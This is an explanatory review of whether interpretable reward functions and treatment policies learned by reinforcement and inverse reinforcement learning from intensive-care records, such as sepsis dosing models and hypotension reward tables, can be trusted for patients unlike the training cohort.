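# Can interpretable treatment rewards and policies learned from medical records be trusted for patients unlike the training cohort?

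## Rewards, policies and how they are learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems in which each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. Medical treatment is often such a problem, since a doctor gives a drug, sees how the patient responds and adjusts the dose. Researchers have therefore applied the method to hospital records, especially those from intensive care units, where monitors and laboratories produce many measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) counted 21 such studies between 2010 and 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing.

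Rewards and policies can both be learned from patient records. A reward describes numerically what treatment appears to aim at, and a policy specifies what to do for a patient in a given condition. Either can take a form that a clinician can read, such as a short table of weights or a small decision tree. Trust is hardest to justify for patients who differ from the training cohort, the people whose records were used for learning, although being readable can make a reward or policy seem trustworthy.

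### A sepsis patient as states, actions and rewards

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Komorowski (2019) explains in *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* that inflammatory substances widen the blood vessels and make the smallest ones leak, which leaves too little blood to fill them and lowers blood pressure. Doctors mainly treat this with intravenous fluids, which refill the vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow them to raise blood pressure. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, but large volumes are associated with kidney injury, respiratory failure and death, and about half of all fluid boluses fail to increase the heart's output. Nobody knows the right balance for an individual patient, and practice varies widely. This variation makes it possible to learn from patient records, because researchers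 can compare the outcomes of different doses.

Suppose a 64-year-old man has pneumonia. His mean arterial pressure has dropped to 58 mmHg, and his blood lactate, a sign of poorly supplied tissue, has risen to 4 mmol/L. Over the next two or three days, his doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give him.

His state is what the hospital's system records about him at one moment, including age, blood pressure, lactate and urine output. It captures much less than his actual condition, and Komorowski likens it to "looking through the keyhole of physiology". An action is a treatment choice at one time step, in this case a dose range of fluid paired with a dose range of vasopressor. The dynamics are the probabilities that a patient moves from one state to the next under each action, which Liu and colleagues compare to a prognosis. The standard mathematical framework, the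 Markov decision process, assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The model therefore accounts for two litres of fluid that the man received in the ambulance only if the state includes them.

A reward is a number that expresses how desirable a state, an action or a change of state is. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. It resembles a clinical protocol but can distinguish many more kinds of patient. The behaviour policy is the one that clinicians in the records were in effect following, whether or not anyone had written it down.

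What the learning tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards along a patient's course, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Komorowski lists one real patient's course as six rows of state, action and reward. The patient received a little fluid, then a moderate dose of vasopressor as well, then fluid alone, then neither drug, and died. Every reward is zero except the last, which is −100. The return from the first step is $0.99^5 \times (-100)$, or about −95, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and about −59 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more over a longer stay. If the outcome is 18 steps away, or three days at four hours a step, it keeps 83% of its weight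 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 15% with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Because the same dose can turn out well for one patient and badly for another, the useful quantity is the expected return of an action. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the standard equation for it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value $Q^*$ of giving dose $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities $P$, assuming that every later dose is the best available. A policy that picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state is optimal for the reward and dynamics used in the equation. If either is wrong, we can't conclude that the policy is best for the man with pneumonia.

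### Three ways of learning from records

Behaviour cloning needs only pairs of states and actions. It fits a model to predict what clinicians gave patients in a particular state, such as those who resembled the man with pneumonia. When there are few states, counting is enough. If clinicians chose a certain pair of doses on 30 out of 100 visits to a state, the cloned policy gives that pair a probability of 0.3. The result is an estimate of the behaviour policy. Because the method uses neither rewards nor outcomes, it cannot distinguish a dose that saved patients from one that harmed them, and anyone who follows the cloned policy is assuming that the usual practice deserves repeating. High predictive accuracy can also be misleading. In the records that Komorowski used, the vasopressor dose was zero in 83% of the time steps, so a rule of never giving vasopressors would agree with the clinicians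 on that drug 83% of the time but be useless to a patient in shock.

Offline reinforcement learning adds outcomes and an explicit goal, and it learns a policy from stored records alone, without trying any action on patients. The analyst first defines a reward, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. In the simplest version, the analyst then estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action led from one state to another. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, computes its value in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. The output is a policy and a value for every action in every state. Such a policy can in principle outperform the clinicians it learned from, since it can combine one doctor's early use of vasopressors with another's restraint with fluids.

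Reinforcement learning can also fail in ways that cloning cannot. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that these algorithms tend to overestimate the return of actions absent from the records. A procedure that always picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick overestimated actions. This is why support matters. Support is the set of state and action combinations that occur often enough in the records to learn from.

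The handwritten reward is a second problem. A reward based only on survival ignores cost and length of stay, and it comes so late that it is hard to tell which decisions led to it. Intermediate rewards make this easier but may produce a bad policy. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis model whose reward penalised high organ-failure scores. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, these patients had received aggressive treatment and still had high scores, so the treatment looked ineffective. The records contained no comparable patients who went without it, so there was no evidence that withholding it was worse.

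Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from clinicians' recorded decisions, so nobody has to write it by hand. It uses the sequences of states and actions, usually with some estimate of the dynamics, and assumes that clinicians chose, at least roughly, the actions that best served some goal. A common version expresses the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as blood pressure, lactate and urine output. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes the policy that would maximise the return under them, compares that policy with what the clinicians did, and adjusts the weights until the two agree as closely as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then compute a policy from the final weights.

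If clinicians reliably raised the vasopressor dose whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg but tolerated low urine output for hours, the fitted reward would put a heavy weight on pressure and a light one on urine output. A doctor can read and dispute these weights, which is an advantage over a reward encoded in a neural network. But the weights are inferred from clinicians' decisions, not from patients' outcomes, so a mistaken habit would look like a treatment goal.

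The same readable tree or table therefore means different things depending on how it was learned. A cloned policy describes what clinicians usually do, and an inferred reward describes what they appear to be aiming for. Only offline reinforcement learning with a stated goal produces a policy that is meant to improve on their treatment, and it depends most on estimating the effects of treatment correctly.

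### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for this field with the AI Clinician, a model presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 80% of 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis to five intensive care units at one Boston teaching hospital. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including demographics, vital signs and laboratory values, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this record into four-hour steps, averaging measurements such as heart rate and summing quantities such as urine output.

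A description in 48 variables almost never recurs exactly, so the team had to group similar moments before it could count anything. It used k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups around central points, and obtained 750 clusters. Each cluster is one state, and two further states stand for discharge and death. The distance between patients gives all the standardised variables equal weight, so magnesium counts as much as mean arterial pressure. Komorowski concedes that a clinician would rank them very differently.

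The team divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each. One level is no dose, and the other four each hold a quarter of the nonzero doses. The 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels are the possible actions.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Share of time steps | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Share of time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 23% | none | 83% |
| 2 | up to 50 | 19% | up to 0.08 | 4% |
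| 3 | 50–180 | 20% | 0.08–0.22 | 4% |
| 4 | 180–530 | 19% | 0.22–0.45 | 4% |
| 5 | over 530 | 19% | over 0.45 | 5% |

If the man with pneumonia receives 300 mL of fluid in four hours and noradrenaline at 0.1 µg/kg/min, he is at level 4 for fluid and level 3 for vasopressor. He would be at the same levels with 500 mL and 0.2 µg/kg/min, although his doctors would consider the difference important.

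The final reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. Every earlier step had a reward of zero, and the discount factor was 0.99. Komorowski explains that the team did not reward short-term improvements, such as a normal blood pressure or a falling lactate, because nobody knows the best targets for an individual patient and because trials have shown that improving such measures can worsen long-term survival.

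The team estimated the dynamics by counting transitions in the training data. Of the 18,800 possible combinations of state and action, 72.5% never occurred. The team also deleted the rarest transitions, because a single lucky recovery or recording error could otherwise make a bad dose appear to lead to discharge. That raised the share of combinations without usable data to 80%, leaving an average of about five of the 25 dose combinations per state. The AI Clinician therefore chooses the option that appears best among those that doctors in Boston had used reasonably often.

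Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models from different samples and clusterings and selected one by its estimated performance on the remaining 20% of the Boston data. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the clinicians, although such estimates can have a small effective sample size when the two policies differ a lot. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have given patients in the test data vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the 17% they actually received.

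Later work has kept much of this design. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects patients the same way and uses 25 actions, and *medR* (2026) uses the same five-by-five grid on newer data. Other researchers have begun to question individual parts of the design. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines step length, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns the objective from clinical narratives instead of specifying it by hand.

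### Where the records come from

Much of the research relies on a few databases that hospitals have opened to outsiders. MIMIC comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The AI Clinician was built with data from its third version. The current version holds 94,458 intensive-care stays of 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022, according to *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). The eICU database covers 200,859 stays in 335 units at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). It is a public extract of the larger archive used to test the AI Clinician. AmsterdamUMCdb, from the Netherlands, contained 23,106 admissions between 2003 and 2016, according to *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*. DANS's *How to reuse data* (2026) presents an enlarged version with about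 78,000 admissions, extending to 2023.

A model trained only on MIMIC reflects the patients, clinical habits and record-keeping of one Boston hospital, however many stays the data include. That hospital takes no part in the eICU programme, so eICU can be used for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from hospitals that had no part in its training.

### The argument for trust

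A doctor in another hospital who can read such a model's reward or policy still needs a reason to rely on what it recommends for the man with pneumonia. An argument from readability to trust needs five premises.

The first premise is that what the clinician reads is what drives the recommendation. This is true of a model that is interpretable by design, because its readable form computes the recommendation. For example, a doctor can follow a printed decision tree to its end and find the dose there. The premise may not hold for a post hoc explanation, which is a separate account, made afterwards, of what an unreadable model did. Komorowski and colleagues call their model's decisions "clinically interpretable", but their evidence is a random forest, a second model fitted to rank the variables that best predict the use of each drug. The ranking looked medically sensible, but it does not show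 how a particular patient's state led to a particular dose.

The second premise is that the data uniquely determine that structure, a property statisticians call identifiability. If two different rewards explain the clinicians' decisions equally well, the one a doctor reads was selected by someone's choice or by an accident of the software, and the other might recommend a different dose. Policies raise a similar concern. The 500 candidates for the AI Clinician all came from one set of records, each with its own states and policy, and the doctor would see only the selected one.

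The third premise is that the structure reflects the aims and effects of treatment, not artefacts of the records. The best-known danger is confounding, which occurs when something influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Sicker patients receive more vasopressor and also die more often, so the drug can look harmful when it is not. Other artefacts are less obvious. For example, Komorowski describes patients who were still gravely ill when data collection stopped at 48 hours but were alive at 90 days. Their last recorded dose receives the full +100 reward, though it may have had little to do with their survival.

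The fourth premise is that the structure holds for the new patient. The AI Clinician assigns each new patient to the nearest of its 750 clusters and recommends the dose for that cluster. Even a patient who resembles nobody in the Boston records has a nearest cluster. Such patients might appear if a hospital moved the model from intensive care to its emergency department. Missing data can also change which cluster a patient is assigned to. When Komorowski randomly deleted 10% of the values in the test data, 28% of the records moved to a different cluster, and when 20% were deleted, 43% moved. The variables that most influenced the assignment were seldom missing in those hospitals, which is reassuring for them but not for a hospital that measures less.

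The fifth premise is that a clinician who reads the structure will notice when it does not hold. No model suits every patient, so the safety of those it does not suit depends on the clinician. Analysis of old records cannot establish this premise; the evidence has to come from studying how doctors at work respond to good and bad recommendations. Suppose that the man with pneumonia also has heart failure that none of the recorded variables captures, and that the relevant line of the policy recommends more fluid for low blood pressure and high lactate. That line is easy to read and would be sensible for many patients, but nothing in it marks him as an exception.

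## Readable rewards inferred from clinicians' decisions

A reward may transfer better than a policy to patients unlike the training cohort, because doctors can pursue the same goal by different means. Suppose the doctors in the records start a vasopressor whenever mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg, to keep the kidneys supplied with blood. A man with long-standing high blood pressure may need a higher pressure for that. At 70 mmHg, a policy that copied the doctors' rule would leave him untreated, but a reward based on their goal would still favour treatment. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, give this as a reason to infer goals from records, since a system built on them should "generalize more robustly to new situations". They argue that asking doctors for their goals is not enough, because people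 leave out whatever seems obvious.

However, choosing treatments from a reward also requires a model of the dynamics, and records contain the least information about the dynamics of unusual patients. Inferring the reward also requires records of patients in whom the clinicians' goal varies separately from whatever usually accompanies it. If urine output rises with blood pressure in nearly every patient, doctors who care about urine output and doctors who care about blood pressure will make the same decisions. Their decisions would differ only for patients in whom the two don't rise together, such as those whose kidneys have failed and who produce little urine at any pressure.

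Earlier work showed that an inferred reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on this result and proposes a way to choose the dynamics in which an expert should give the next demonstration. Researchers who work with hospital records cannot choose these dynamics. A single hospital does treat patients whose bodies respond differently, but a method that estimates one set of dynamics for all of them makes no use of those differences.

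### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A common way of inferring a reward comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the weighted sum of features that serves as a state's reward as $\theta^\top f_s$, where $f_s$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. In intensive care, one feature could be 1 in every hour with adequate blood pressure and 0 otherwise. Adding up the features along a course of treatment $\zeta$ gives its feature counts $f_\zeta$, in this case the number of hours with adequate pressure. The algorithm looks for a probability distribution over possible courses whose average counts equal the average $\tilde f$ in the records:

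$$\sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the clinicians' true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, two policies with equal average counts earn the same return, whatever the true weights are. An algorithm that matches the clinicians' counts can therefore do as well as they do by their own standard without finding the right weights. But this holds only while the dynamics stay the same. In patients who respond differently to treatment, the counts will no longer match, and a policy computed from the wrong weights may do worse than the clinicians would.

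Many distributions satisfy the equation. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no course over another beyond what the match requires. For problems in which each action has a certain result, it has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Courses with equal reward are equally likely, and a course becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

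Suppose that treatment A gives patients 10 hours of adequate pressure and treatment B gives them 8, and that clinicians chose A for 73 patients out of 100. The recorded average is 9.46 hours. With a weight of zero, both treatments are equally likely and the model's average is 9. The gradient is the recorded average minus the model's average, which is positive here, so the algorithm raises the weight. At a weight of 0.5, A is $e^{0.5 \times 2} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as B, so its probability is 73% and the averages agree. The model treats the 27 choices of B as random variation, though the clinicians may have had good reasons for them.

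Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route on trips held out from training, compared with 72% for a model that always picks the fastest route. Driving suits the method because the researchers had a map, and a driver who turns left reliably ends up in the street on the left. When actions have random results, the method relies on an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption is doubtful in intensive care, where doctors choose doses partly to guard against bad outcomes.

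### A reward table for low blood pressure

Hospital records don't specify how a patient's state will change under treatment, so researchers must estimate these dynamics as well as the reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did this for hypotension, or low blood pressure, using the records of 16,502 patients in MIMIC-III. They divided each stay into half-hour steps and distinguished 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and designed to recover rewards that stay useful when the dynamics change.

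The adversarial method trains two models against each other. A policy generates simulated courses of treatment. A discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given transition (a state, an action and the next state) came from the real records. The algorithm turns this estimate into a reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is zero if the transition seems equally likely to be real or simulated and positive if it seems more likely to be real. It retrains the policy to increase this reward, simulates new courses and retrains the discriminator. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish simulated courses from real ones.

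The original method needs an environment where it can try any policy. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had only records, so they built a simulator from nearest neighbours. To simulate a dose, it finds the recorded states most similar to the patient's in which doctors gave that dose, and uses what happened next in one of them. This keeps the simulation close to real data. When there are too few similar states, the simulator uses less similar ones or the results of the closest dose doctors gave. For an unusual patient, the simulated effect may therefore come from a different kind of patient or a different dose. To limit this problem, the researchers started the process with a policy they had trained to imitate clinicians.

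Intensive care doctors told the researchers that they think of measurements in ranges, such as acceptable or concerning. The readable reward is therefore a table that divides each of five measurements into three ranges: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). The algorithm learns the boundaries between ranges and a reward for each of the $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Using all 18 available clinical measurements would have produced about 387 million combinations.

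The table $g(s)$ is only part of the reward used in training. In the adversarial method, a second function $h$ absorbs effects of the dynamics:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When these rewards are summed with discounting, the $h$ terms cancel at every intermediate step, so in theory they do not affect which policy is best, and a clinician can read $g$ and ignore $h$. In practice, both are approximations learned from limited data, and the researchers measured how closely a policy trained on both together agreed with clinicians.

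The researchers compared the policies on the held-out fifth of patients. The imitation policy chose the same combination of doses as the clinicians in 73.69% of steps. The policy trained with an unreadable neural-network reward matched them in 71.08%, and the policy trained with the readable table in 64.43%, almost seven percentage points lower. Many of the table-based policy's mismatches were only one dose level, but the main ones occurred at high doses, so the table is least faithful for the patients who received the most treatment. The researchers suspect that five measurements cannot capture what doctors consider in extreme cases.

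The table is also not a simplified copy of the unreadable reward. When the researchers fitted a decision tree with 243 endpoints to that reward, the tree's typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two rewards led to fairly similar treatment, but a doctor who reads the table learns little about the unreadable reward.

To keep the table short, the researchers penalised nonzero entries, and only about 73 of the 243 cells kept a substantial reward. An entry near zero may mean that clinicians are indifferent to that combination of measurements, or that it occurred too rarely for the data to outweigh the penalty. The second possibility is a particular concern for patients unlike the cohort, since they are more likely to fall into rare cells.

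A practising intensivist reviewed the result. The table gave low rewards to low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate, and he confirmed that fluids and vasopressors are meant to raise blood pressure and urine output. The urine threshold matched his own. The lower boundary for blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was below what he expected, but he thought it could make sense if doctors act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He objected to some intermediate rewards that penalised abnormal creatinine more than abnormal blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. The review increased his confidence in choosing a reward, but it was one person's judgement, and he might also have found a reason to accept a surprising threshold that was wrong.

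Across repeated training runs, the combinations with extreme rewards stayed similar, while the order of the intermediate ones varied. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that many rewards can fit the same decisions and that other readable ones may exist. The stable part of their table is also the least informative, because doctors already know that very low blood pressure with little urine is bad. Treatment decisions often depend on the intermediate states. The man with pneumonia in the earlier example has a blood pressure of 58 mmHg, above the table's lower boundary. If his other measurements also fall in the middle ranges, the preference a doctor reads for him may depend on which training run the researchers kept.

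### Goals that depend on the treatment itself

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez write that a doctor who says a vasopressor is meant to raise blood pressure may fail to mention wanting to keep the dose low because of the drug's risks. Their table cannot include that goal because it assigns rewards only to the patient's state. If 0.1 and 0.3 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline would bring the man's pressure into the same range and leave his other measurements unchanged, both doses receive the same reward. The harm of the higher dose can count only if it later appears in one of the five measurements, and none of them directly measures the loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut that high doses can cause.

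The algorithm must still account for doctors' restraint in the records, perhaps misleadingly. Doctors who accept a somewhat low pressure to avoid a high dose will look as if they care less about pressure. This could be one reason the boundary came out as low as 47. The error would matter for a patient to whom the drug is unusually dangerous. His doctor would reduce the dose, but nothing in the table would directly lead a policy computed from it to do the same.

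Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses a reward based only on states to separate goals from dynamics, and this separation is the reason to hope that the reward will transfer. Adding the dose to the table would weaken that reason, although leaving it out omits one of the doctors' goals.

Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, offer a way to include side effects. In their counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is a preference over the predicted results of each possible treatment. For a cancer patient with tumour volume $U$ and side effects $Z$, it is

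$$R(h_t, a) = w_U\, \mathbb{E}\left[U_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t\right] + w_Z\, \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{t+1}[a] \mid h_t\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the patient's history of measurements and treatments, and $U_{t+1}[a]$ is the tumour volume that would follow if the doctor chose action $a$. Both weights are negative because doctors want smaller tumours and fewer side effects. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, treatment would lead to a tumour volume of 0.4 and side effects of 0.6, while no treatment would lead to 0.7 and 0.2. With weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects, treatment scores −0.46 and no treatment −0.55, so the doctor treats. Swapping the weights gives scores of −0.54 and −0.35, so the doctor waits. The ratio of the weights is a readable measure of how aggressively a doctor treats.

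Bica and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they had set the weights themselves and could check the answer. For a cautious doctor with weights of −0.3 on the tumour and −0.7 on side effects, the method recovered the preference across ten runs. A comparison method that used only current measurements, without the patient's history, did not. They then applied their method to 6,631 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. It matched 83.4% of doctors' decisions, against at most 77.5% for the alternatives. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which is consistent with medical guidelines.

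It is less clear that these weights describe goals. Doctors give antibiotics to clear an infection, and fever is a sign that there may be one. A weight on temperature could reflect that doctors use fever as a cue, and Bica and colleagues describe their model as identifying the factors that drive decisions. The difference matters for a patient with a weakened immune system, who can have a serious infection without fever. The goal of lowering his temperature would give no reason to treat him, even though he still has an infection to clear.

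A doctor can read the reward weights but not the recurrent neural network that predicts what each treatment would do. Those predictions are reliable only if the records contain every confounder. If they are wrong for a patient, the method can favour the wrong treatment even when the weights are correct.

### When the recorded care was not the best care

These methods assume that clinicians' decisions were close to the best ones for their goals. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* notes that clinical practice often violates this assumption because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Maximum-entropy methods can tolerate random lapses, since they treat a worse course of treatment as less likely rather than impossible. But if most doctors share a mistaken habit, the inferred reward would still include it as a goal.

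In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) use a reward that weights changes in named indicators, such as organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate. They warn that these indicators reflect current practice, which may be far from optimal, so they also searched the records for the measurements most strongly linked to death. The search added blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of clotting. These additions are easy to read, but a measurement can predict death without being something that fluids or vasopressors improve.

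Bad decisions can also be removed before the final reward is learned. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did this with 4,488 hypotension patients and 6,224 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. They first inferred a reward from everyone by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They then scored each patient's care by how far the expected reward of the chosen actions, $r_{sel}$, fell short of the best available, $r_{opt}$:

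$$C = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[r_{opt}(t) - r_{sel}(t)\bigr]\right)$$

Care that always follows the best action scores 1, and an average shortfall of 0.1 gives a score of about 0.90. In their main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring half of patients and inferred the reward again from the rest.

The discarded care was not clearly worse for patients. Being discarded did not correlate significantly with death in hospital for either hypotension (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). The researchers note that death is a crude measure, but the result leaves little evidence that the method found mistakes rather than differences in treatment. The method also uses the first reward, learned from all the care, to identify deviant care. A patient with an unusual condition may need unusual treatment, so pruning can remove records that would help similar patients later.

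The effects of pruning also differed between demographic groups. Among hypotension patients, the gap between Black and White patients in expected reward loss was 0.0098 (p = 0.026) on a scale from −1 to 1. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment, and report similar findings for single patients and those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. They found no such differences in sepsis. The paper is inconsistent, because its introduction places the differences in sepsis and its table marks a difference by language where the text reports one by insurance. The reported benefit is also a gain in inferred reward, not in measured health. White patients made up 86% of the hypotension group and Black patients 8%, so the consensus mostly reflects how doctors treated White patients. The inferred reward cannot show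 whether a departure from the consensus was worse care or a sensible adjustment.

One advantage of a readable reward is that people can inspect such results. After pruning, the sepsis states with the highest rewards had an average inspired oxygen fraction of 1.00, or pure oxygen. Doctors give pure oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so it is an implausible goal of treatment. Bovenzi and colleagues describe these states as closer to clinical norms, but a doctor who saw this value would have reason to question the reward.

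In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) interpret deviant care in the opposite way. They assume that the doctors were right and calculate how much missing information would explain their decisions. Suppose that treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and B for everyone else, that doctors always choose correctly, and that the records omit blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Benac and Doshi-Velez also co-wrote the pruning study, so the two interpretations come from overlapping teams working on the same disease and database.

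The method first fits an ordinary reward to all patients, then finds the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the recorded decisions look near-optimal. On hypotension data from MIMIC-IV, agreement with clinicians rose from 63.22% to 89.41%. The average adjustment was 5.63 when the model had all the recorded measurements and 13.66 when it had only the time, so larger adjustments do seem to reflect missing information. However, the higher agreement doesn't show how well the method would predict decisions for new patients, because it fits each adjustment to the same decisions used to measure agreement. A doctor's bad habit could also produce the same adjustment as an unrecorded bedside examination, so we can't tell from the records alone whether to discard unusual care or defer to it.

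Doctors who are still treating patients can explain what the records omit. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating departures from a learned policy as clinicians' errors, and proposes learning from cases where clinicians override a system's recommendations. This works only once a system is in use, and the overrides can also be mistaken.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* learns a reward from doctors' written accounts, without assuming that their decisions were near-optimal. A large language model read discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and rated each hospital course from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (a good recovery). On 150 summaries, its ratings agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The team then trained the reward to give higher totals to better-rated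 courses. But doctors write these summaries knowing how the patient fared, so a high rating may reflect a mild illness or good luck as much as good treatment.

This reward depends on the dose as well as the patient's state, so unlike the hypotension table, it can express a preference for less treatment. For patients with mild organ failure, it gave lower values to higher doses. But it is a neural network, so it is harder to read than the table, and clinicians can inspect it only through charts of its output.

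The team also tested the reward on 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam, using a version limited to the measurements available in both databases. Without retraining, patients' total rewards had a correlation of 0.74 with days alive and free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.48 for the full version in Boston. Most of the increase probably comes from differences between the patients, since the correlation for a simple survival reward also rose, from 0.38 to 0.68. The result suggests that the reward can still rank courses of illness in another country, but sicker patients fare worse everywhere, and a hand-written reward based on organ failure, lactate and survival reached 0.67. The test of the treatment policies was easier, because the team retrained them on the Amsterdam records before evaluating them.

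## Readable treatment policies

A readable policy gives the treatment for each patient state, so doctors can check the recommendation directly. They can't determine the recommended dose from an inferred reward alone, because the dose also depends on the estimated dynamics.

Researchers call three different things interpretable, and what a clinician reads does not always determine the recommendation. The first is a new policy written as a tree or table, where the link is clearest because a doctor can work out the recommendation by hand. The second is a description of what clinicians already do, which may look the same but only predicts their decisions unless someone decides to follow it as a recommendation. The third is a post hoc explanation, such as a ranking of measurements or a paragraph of text. It comes from a separate procedure, so researchers have to show by experiment that it matches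 the policy.

### Describing clinicians with trees and beliefs

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, describe clinicians' decisions with a tree that adapts as a patient's history grows. An ordinary decision tree sends each patient either left or right at a branch. In POETREE, each branch gives a probability of going right:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $x$ contains the current measurements and a numerical summary of the patient's history, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each end point, or leaf, contains a probability for every action, an updated history summary for the next visit, and a prediction of the next measurements. The algorithm starts with one branch and splits a leaf only if the split improves predictions for patients set aside for validation.

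A branch that weighs every measurement is hard to read. To display the tree, the researchers keep only the most heavily weighted measurement at each branch and turn it into a threshold. A doctor may therefore read a simpler tree than the one the algorithm trained, and the premise holds only if the simplified tree also makes the predictions. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) criticises this step because it sacrifices performance, especially with many measurements.

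Pace and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients whose doctor treated anyone with a positive test at the current visit or either of the previous two. POETREE, their method for learning decision trees, recovered this rule almost perfectly. They then used the records of 1,625 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of dementia, to predict when doctors ordered a brain scan. The resulting tree resembled published guidelines, with scans continuing until the diagnosis was clear. At 8.4% of visits, the tree gave a probability of at least 90% that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor did not. Some of these missing scans may have been oversights, but the tree used only a dementia rating and the previous scan result, so the doctors may have had reasons that it could not include.

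Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model. POETREE scored 8.3 out of 10, and a neural network with a ranking of important features scored 0.3. An ordinary decision tree that did not use patient history scored highest, at 9.3. In a separate test on intensive care records, it predicted antibiotic prescriptions no better than chance.

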